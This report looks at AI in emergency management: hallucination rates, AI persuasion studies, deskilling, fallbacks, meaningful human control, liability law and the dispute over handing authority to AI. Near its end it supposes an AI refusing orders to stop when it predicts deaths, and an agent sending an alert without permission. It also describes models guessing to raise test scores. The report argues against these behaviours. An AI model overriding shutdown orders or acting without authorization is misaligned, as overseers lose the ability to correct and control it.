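Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can read a long emergency plan in seconds and answer questions about it in plain English, but they sometimes give wrong answers confidently. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and engineering, measures this with a *hallucination rate*. This is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model answered wrongly, answered partially or declined.

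At maximum effort, the rate was 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026) gives rates of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

A rate of 59 percent does not mean that 59 percent of the model's answers are wrong, because the calculation leaves out everything it got right. The test's overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the published figures allow a fuller comparison of some models:

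| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Fable 5.2 has a high hallucination rate but gives far more right answers than the other models. Compared with Gemini 4 Carbon, it gives 21 more right answers and about seven more wrong ones per 100 questions. Carbon is therefore the better adviser only if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. That could easily be true of a question about which chemicals are burning, but is less likely for a question about which office keeps the spare radios.

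Models may guess partly because many tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. Settings also affect how often a model guesses. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was only 4 percent at medium effort. An emergency office that changes a model or its settings should therefore measure its guessing rate again.

These figures come from a test of recall. A model that can consult the county's plans and live gauges might make fewer errors, or different ones. The office can find out by asking the model a hundred questions about those plans, including some that they do not answer.

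### Why a convincing explanation proves little

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives commanders a reason to be cautious about relying on a model's explanations to spot its wrong answers. Its four experiments, with 6,923 people, compared AI systems with human persuaders, including world-champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Most participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI system that tried to win them over.

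The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. It also raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers did. When the AI coached the debaters it had beaten, the gap narrowed but did not close.

The AI seems to have won by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People mostly could not tell which persuaders were making things up.

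An official who took 30 seconds to check each claim would need six minutes for 12 claims and more than 18 minutes for 37, which is longer than the whole review window in the grid example.

The experiment differs from emergency advice in important ways, since the researchers told the AI to persuade and the participants were members of the public with little at stake. The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the topic. Most of the AI's effect had faded after five to ten months, which is too slow to help someone who has to decide in ten minutes.

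More generally, a model can write a convincing explanation for a bad recommendation. A convincing explanation is evidence that a recommendation is right only to the extent that right recommendations are more likely than wrong ones to have one. Suppose a model is right 95 percent of the time, which is odds of 19 to 1, and writes a convincing explanation for 95 percent of its right recommendations and 90 percent of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation then raises the odds only to about 20 to 1. If it makes the official much more confident than that, it has done harm.

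In five studies with 731 participants, cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking its answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. *Trusting the Tool* cites a warning that fluent help from a language model can leave people feeling that they understand a subject when they have learned little about it.

A useful answer from a language model would be short and point to evidence the official can check. An official could confirm "Gauge 14 reads 6.2 metres, and the plan's trigger is 6.0" on another screen in seconds. Three paragraphs about soil saturation would take much longer to check, and most officials could not tell whether they were right. An office can require a source for each fact and limit replies to about 50 words, though the word limit only makes answers easier to check and does not make them more accurate.

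An official with a few spare minutes can also ask a separate copy of the model to argue for the opposite decision. If that argument is just as convincing, the first explanation proved little, and the official should go back to the measurements. A convincing counterargument is not a reason to reverse the decision, because a persuasive model can also make a strong case against a correct recommendation.

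### Skills that fade without use

All of these checks depend on someone who can tell a good forecast from a bad one. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation makes such people harder to find. Designers automate a process partly because they consider the operator unreliable, then expect the same operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator gets little practice in the meantime, and may need more skill to handle a failure than to do the normal work. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may require the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

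She also noted that early automated plants depended on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience. Emergency services could face the same problem when the forecasters and dispatchers who learned their work without AI retire.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four centres in Poland that had started using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4 percent of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI. The drop was six percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

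Critics have questioned whether lost skill explains the drop. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other things may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, lower than their rate before AI was introduced. AI normally raises detection, so workload or the mix of patients may well have changed. The study is a good reason to measure unaided performance elsewhere, but it does not establish how quickly AI erodes skill.

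Research on airline pilots suggests which skills fade with automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft and read its instruments fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. If emergency work is similar, a grid operator will remember how to open a circuit breaker but may struggle to work out which one to open.

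Evidence about control rooms comes mostly from simulations. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people did worse when the automation failed. This effect was clearest when the automation chose the action rather than only analysing information. This is a reason to have people choose the action in some cases even where the automation chooses well, if they get enough of these cases to stay in practice.

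### Practising without the machine

Real failures are too rare to keep people in practice. If a control room had five shifts and its system failed once every two years, each shift would face a failure about once in ten years. Many operators would change jobs before seeing one.

Services that handle many cases can have staff handle a small share of them without the machine. If the machine is right 95 percent of the time and a dispatcher 85 percent, dispatchers who handle 20 of every 1,000 calls without it will make about two more errors than if they had always followed it. A service can reduce the harm by choosing less urgent calls for this. It also learns from the unaided calls how well its staff perform without help. Dispatchers should still practise the most urgent calls in simulation, since less urgent ones will not prepare them.

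A county that faces a major flood once in a decade has to rely on drills. The system should be off from the start in some drills, fail halfway through in others, and in others keep running on old data while the screen looks normal. The last case is probably the hardest, because staff have to notice the failure before they can respond to it. Experience may not help them notice it. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not reported.

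Drills also have to include recommendations that look odd but are right. If every surprising recommendation in training is wrong, staff learn to override anything surprising, and in a real emergency they will overrule good advice. Trainers should score both accepting bad advice and overruling good advice. They should also time each step to find out how long the review window really is.

Some evidence suggests that training helps people judge when to trust AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found the academy group better calibrated about AI and less prone to automation bias. The two groups differ in many ways besides training, so the comparison cannot show how much training contributed. The result is still more encouraging than Skitka's experiments, in which explaining automation bias to students only partly helped.

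### When the data stop arriving

Disasters often destroy the equipment forecasts depend on. The day after Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, more than 95 percent of the island's mobile phone sites were out of service, according to the US Federal Communications Commission. The storm also destroyed the island's weather radar. An official there without a satellite link could not have used a language model running in a distant data centre.

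People who receive a forecast and then lose contact can be worse off than if they had never had one, because they miss any corrections. After the earthquake of 11 March 2011, the Japan Meteorological Agency first predicted a tsunami of 3 metres for the coasts of Iwate and Fukushima and 6 metres for Miyagi. About 28 minutes after the earthquake, it raised the forecast to 6 metres for Iwate and Fukushima and more than 10 metres for Miyagi. Power cuts kept many people from hearing the new warning, so they had only the first one.

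Every forecast should carry an expiry time. If no update arrives by then, staff should stop relying on the old numbers and switch to a printed fallback plan. The plan should list who can give orders when headquarters can't be reached and which measurements staff can still take themselves.

The fallback also needs its own trigger. Suppose a river overflows at 6 metres and rises half a metre an hour in a flood, and clearing the riverside takes four hours. With a good forecast, officials can start the evacuation before the river has risen at all. If they have only a painted gauge on the bridge, they must start when the water reaches 4 metres, because it will rise another 2 while people leave. Some floods that reach 4 metres will never reach 6, so this trigger will cause more needless evacuations. If the river can rise faster than half a metre an hour, the trigger must be lower.

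Someone also has to be at the bridge to read the gauge. The London Ambulance Service had already removed its paper records when its new system began to fail, so it had lost the easiest way to go back to working by hand. An organisation that wants a fallback has to keep paying for the equipment and for people who know how to use it, even if years pass without a failure.

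## Who answers for a decision the machine recommended

Even with good checks and a working fallback, an official will sometimes follow a wrong recommendation from a machine, and someone then has to answer for the result. It seems unfair to blame a person who had no real influence over that result, and an official who had one minute to approve an order may have had very little influence.

### What meaningful human control requires

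The term *meaningful human control* comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments endorsed it before anyone had defined it precisely. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for it, adapted from a philosophical theory of moral responsibility.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts those reasons depend on. The test is what the system would do if something relevant were different. One of their examples is a program that seemed to have learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It was detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A flood model that relies on upstream rain could similarly be right for years, because heavy rain came before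 every flood, and then miss the first flood from the sea.

*Tracing* means that people can link what the system did to at least one of its designers or users who understands what it can do and knows that others may hold them responsible. That person's decision can come long before the accident. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving.

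Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. The system can track the reasons of legislators or planners rather than the operator's, so a pre-authorised action can be under meaningful human control. Having a person present is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little. A system can also meet both conditions while pursuing a bad goal.

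### Approving an evacuation in one minute

Suppose that at 2 am a flood model recommends evacuating a riverside district because the chance of a flood has reached 12 percent. In each of two counties, the official on duty approves the order within a minute.

In the first county, the official helped set the 10 percent threshold a year earlier. She or he knows which gauges the model uses and has rehearsed the evacuation. The plan raises the threshold if the only road out is likely to flood. In the second county, the company that sold the software chose the threshold, nobody there knows what it is, and the official started work last week.

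The first county meets both conditions reasonably well. If the road or the county's priorities had been different, the order would have been too, and the decision traces back to someone who understood it. In the second county, the official's name is on the order, but the approval added almost nothing. Ten more minutes would not have helped much, because the official had nothing to check the recommendation against.

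Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people who use a system have a duty to check beforehand that it will let them do what they ought to do. If the second official had been in the job for two years and never asked about the threshold, they would share the blame. An official who started last week can fairly blame whoever put them on duty unprepared. Designers have a matching duty to make such checks possible, so a company that keeps its threshold secret bears more of the responsibility.

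The tracking condition does not settle whose reasons count. Shop owners may want a higher threshold than the families of nursing home residents do, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can agree on the condition and still disagree about whether a system meets it. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) also finds an ambiguity in how philosophers formulate the account. A county can still use the condition as a test. Planners can list a dozen changes that ought to matter, such as a closed bridge or a full shelter, and check whether the model or the plan responds to each one. If neither responds to a full shelter, a person will have to take it into account.

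### The person nearest the accident

Much of the debate about control concerns harm for which nobody is responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite danger, in which people blame someone who had only limited control over an automated system. In a *moral crumple zone*, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of airline pilots, who are legally responsible for an aircraft even while software is flying it.

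Several of the accidents described earlier fit this pattern. The reliability body NERC called FirstEnergy's operators complicit in a blackout that began with a silent software failure. Managers at London's ambulance service blamed their crews, and an Army board wanted to reprimand a Patriot officer who had probably never learned what his order would do.

But it is sometimes right to hold the person at the controls responsible. An airline captain is legally responsible for the flight, but also has years of training and real power, including the power to refuse to take off. FirstEnergy's operators had less power but plenty of contrary evidence, so some of the criticism of them was fair.

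People also defend strict responsibility by arguing that it makes operators careful. The evidence for this is weak, since holding pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in Mosier and Skitka's simulator. It might work better on the people who buy and configure a system, because they have months to be careful.

An inquiry can avoid creating a crumple zone by asking what each person could have known and when, and what they could have changed. The official in the second county could only have accepted or rejected the recommendation. The manager who bought the software could have asked for the threshold, tested it on past floods or refused to sign the contract. But if an inquiry divides the blame among a dozen people, each may leave the repair to the others. An agency therefore needs one named person who answers for the whole system, as well as the official who answers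 for that night's order.

### When oversight protects a bad system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. He argued that the policies then do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can say that a person makes the final decision, and the supplier can say that its product only gives advice.

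Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, before they adopt it. The public would then review and approve the plan. An emergency service could provide that evidence by measuring in drills how often its staff override wrong recommendations and how often they override right ones. The researcher Johannes Walter similarly complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

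One reply is that oversight sometimes works, as it did at the child abuse hotline, where staff had both heard the caller and seen the score. Green's proposal allows for this, since such a service could present evidence that its oversight works.

A stronger reply is that people can die while others wait for proof. Suppose a new flood model would save four lives a year if it is sound but cause 12 deaths a year if it has a serious flaw, and that a six-month review would find the flaw. If the chance of a flaw is 20 percent, adopting the model at once saves an average of 0.8 lives in the first year, while waiting for the review saves 1.6. If the chance is 10 percent, adopting it at once saves 2.4 lives, compared with 1.8 for waiting. The two options save the same number of lives when the chance of a flaw is about one in seven.

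Few agencies could estimate that chance well, which is a reason to start with a review. They can run the new model silently to gather evidence during the delay. Green's argument is also weaker where the existing method is poor, because rejecting a flawed model leaves people relying on a method that may be worse.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act permits high-risk uses of AI but attaches extra duties to them. EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* explains that these uses include systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch or prioritise police, fire and ambulance crews, or triage emergency patients. Copenhagen's cardiac arrest software would probably qualify. A model that recommends evacuating a coast does not obviously fit any of these categories, even though a mistake could kill more people.

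Power grids are also a borderline case. The Act covers AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed that term. Whether a system counts depends on the maker's stated purpose, and systems meant solely to assist users or improve performance are excluded. Two grid operators could therefore get similar advice under different rules because one supplier describes its product as protection and the other as optimisation.

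The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, monitor them, interpret their output, override them, and bring them "to a halt in a safe state". Stopping dispatch software is safe only if staff can carry on by hand. A stop button would have done little to help the London Ambulance Service after it had removed its paper records.

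Makers must also enable these people to remain aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias that the Act names. The article does not mention under-reliance, which was the error in Copenhagen. Awareness is a limited remedy, since explaining automation bias to Skitka's students reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law's focus on makers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A software company that puts a warning on the screen still has no control over how many dispatchers work the night shift.

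The organisation using the system also has a duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A new official who has never seen the threshold would be a poor choice.

It is less clear whether a service could order its staff to accept every alert, as Copenhagen's managers might reasonably have done. Article 14 requires that people be able to disregard the output in any particular situation, but only "as appropriate and proportionate". A standing order with a short list of exceptions would probably comply, because staff could still override an alert when they had a good reason.

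None of these oversight duties applies yet. EU lawmakers planned to apply them to emergency dispatch from 2 August 2026, but that summer they postponed the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Lawmakers delayed the duties partly because the standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines. A duty to train staff about AI already applies, but the amendment that postponed the other duties also weakened this one. Organisations once had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support staff learning.

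### American rules and liability

The United States has no comparable federal law for AI in emergency services. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies a year to start testing and monitoring AI that significantly affects safety, training the people who use it, and providing human oversight. The memorandum covers agencies such as the National Weather Service but not county governments. Counties that want federal preparedness grants must adopt the national incident management system, which establishes who is in charge but does not set accuracy standards for software.

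Liability depends heavily on how much choice an official had. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for negligence but exempts decisions that involve discretion and considerations of public policy. In *Brown v. United States* (1986), an appeals court used this exemption to overturn an award to the families of fishermen who died in a storm after the government failed to repair a weather buoy.

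The Supreme Court explained the limits of the exemption in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) and *United States v. Gaubert* (1991). Applied to a federal evacuation plan, they would lead to roughly these results:

| What the plan says | Official follows the recommendation | Official rejects the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate at a 10 percent chance of flooding | Government is usually immune | Government loses this immunity, but the victim must still prove negligence |
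| Consider evacuating at a 10 percent chance of flooding | Government is usually immune | Government is usually immune |

State law governs claims against counties, and many states make a similar distinction. A binding trigger saves time and makes clear who decided what, but under this rule it also exposes the agency to lawsuits if an official ignores it. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the agency to call its trigger a guideline, which would be easier to defend in court but also easier for officials to ignore in an emergency. A state could correct this by protecting agencies from such lawsuits when their officials either follow a binding trigger or record one of its listed exceptions.

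Where immunity does not apply, a court asks whether the official acted with reasonable care. An official who rejects a correct recommendation leaves a record of having ignored a warning, while one who follows a wrong recommendation can say that the system usually works. Fear of blame may therefore push officials to defer to the machine even when they have good evidence that it is wrong. A log of the evidence for and against the recommendation would give them some protection. Criminal cases are harder to bring because, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note, they usually require the person to have had knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. An official who had one minute to decide and no explanation of the recommendation may have had few of these.

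Directive (EU) 2024/2853 treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so an injured person can claim against the maker of a defective system without proving negligence. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive should move some of the blame away from the nearest operator, but victims will still have to show that the system was defective, and a flood does not show this just because the forecast gave it a 10 percent chance.

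### Should people hand decisions to AI?

In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should give to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some staff at the AI company Anthropic thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument is that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

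Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Constantin (2026), *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but distinguished it from letting AI complete a task such as driving a car. In Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he said that giving AI more freedom in such tasks was often desirable and would "save a lot of lives". He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks.

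Those remarks are consistent with his distinction if the life-critical cases are tasks. Braking a train when the ground starts to shake is a task, while deciding which neighbourhoods get flood walls is governing. An evacuation involves both. Forecasting the depth of the water is a task, but ordering people out of their homes exercises public power, and the threshold for that order determines whose losses count for more. Even a task such as choosing an ambulance for one caller can become governing when a machine does it often enough, because a rule that makes the choice for every caller in a city determines which patients wait.

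In a post quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". For an emergency service, this could mean that elected officials set the threshold in public and can change it, even if a machine then applies it thousands of times without human approval each time.

Wang and Altman's position depends on what they mean by control. If they mean that a person approves every action, earthquake alerts will reach many people too late. If they mean setting limits in advance and being able to change them, their position allows the same automation as Amodei's. Castro also suggests that the executives disagree less in practice than in their rhetoric.

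The view Mills attributes to some Anthropic staff goes further because it concerns authority as well as tasks. A good record of preventing disasters would be a strong reason to let AI act in similar ones, but it would not show that AI should decide how much risk to nursing home residents is acceptable.

### When stopping also costs lives

In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft puts human control ahead of finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down and must let a task fail rather than get around a rule, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans for a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

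Suppose a grid operator has an AI agent disconnect 24 power lines before a solar storm, and a manager orders it to stop after 12. The half-finished plan may be worse than finishing it or never starting, because disconnecting some lines can push more current towards transformers elsewhere. The operator therefore has to decide beforehand whether "stop" means leaving the lines as they are, reconnecting them or finishing the list.

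The manager may also be wrong to stop the system. Suppose managers order a system to stop 100 times, and each time it predicts that stopping will lead to one death. If it is right in 60 cases, always obeying leads to 60 deaths. If continuing leads to two deaths in each of the 40 cases where it is wrong, always ignoring the orders leads to 80. If the system were right in 90 cases, obeying would lead to 90 deaths and ignoring the orders would lead to 20.

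A system should not decide for itself when to refuse an order to stop, even if it is so accurate that refusing could save lives, because the fault that makes a stop necessary may also make the system confident that it should continue. A model that disobeys whenever it predicts that obeying would cause deaths would also be dangerous if someone fed it false data. If last-minute stops have done more harm than good, people can restrict them in advance. Aviation regulators did this when they barred controllers from changing an aircraft's path after its pilot had reported a TCAS advisory, and those regulators can answer for the rule and change it.

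Requiring an AI agent to let a task fail rather than act without permission can delay an emergency alert. In Kerr County, a dispatcher waited for a supervisor's approval while the river rose. An agent following Microsoft's draft would have had to wait too, even if it had predicted the flood perfectly. Letting the agent send the alert without permission would have been faster that night, but the county would have had a system that chose which of its rules to follow. A standing order authorizing the alert in advance would have been just as fast, and the official who signed it would answer for any false alarms.
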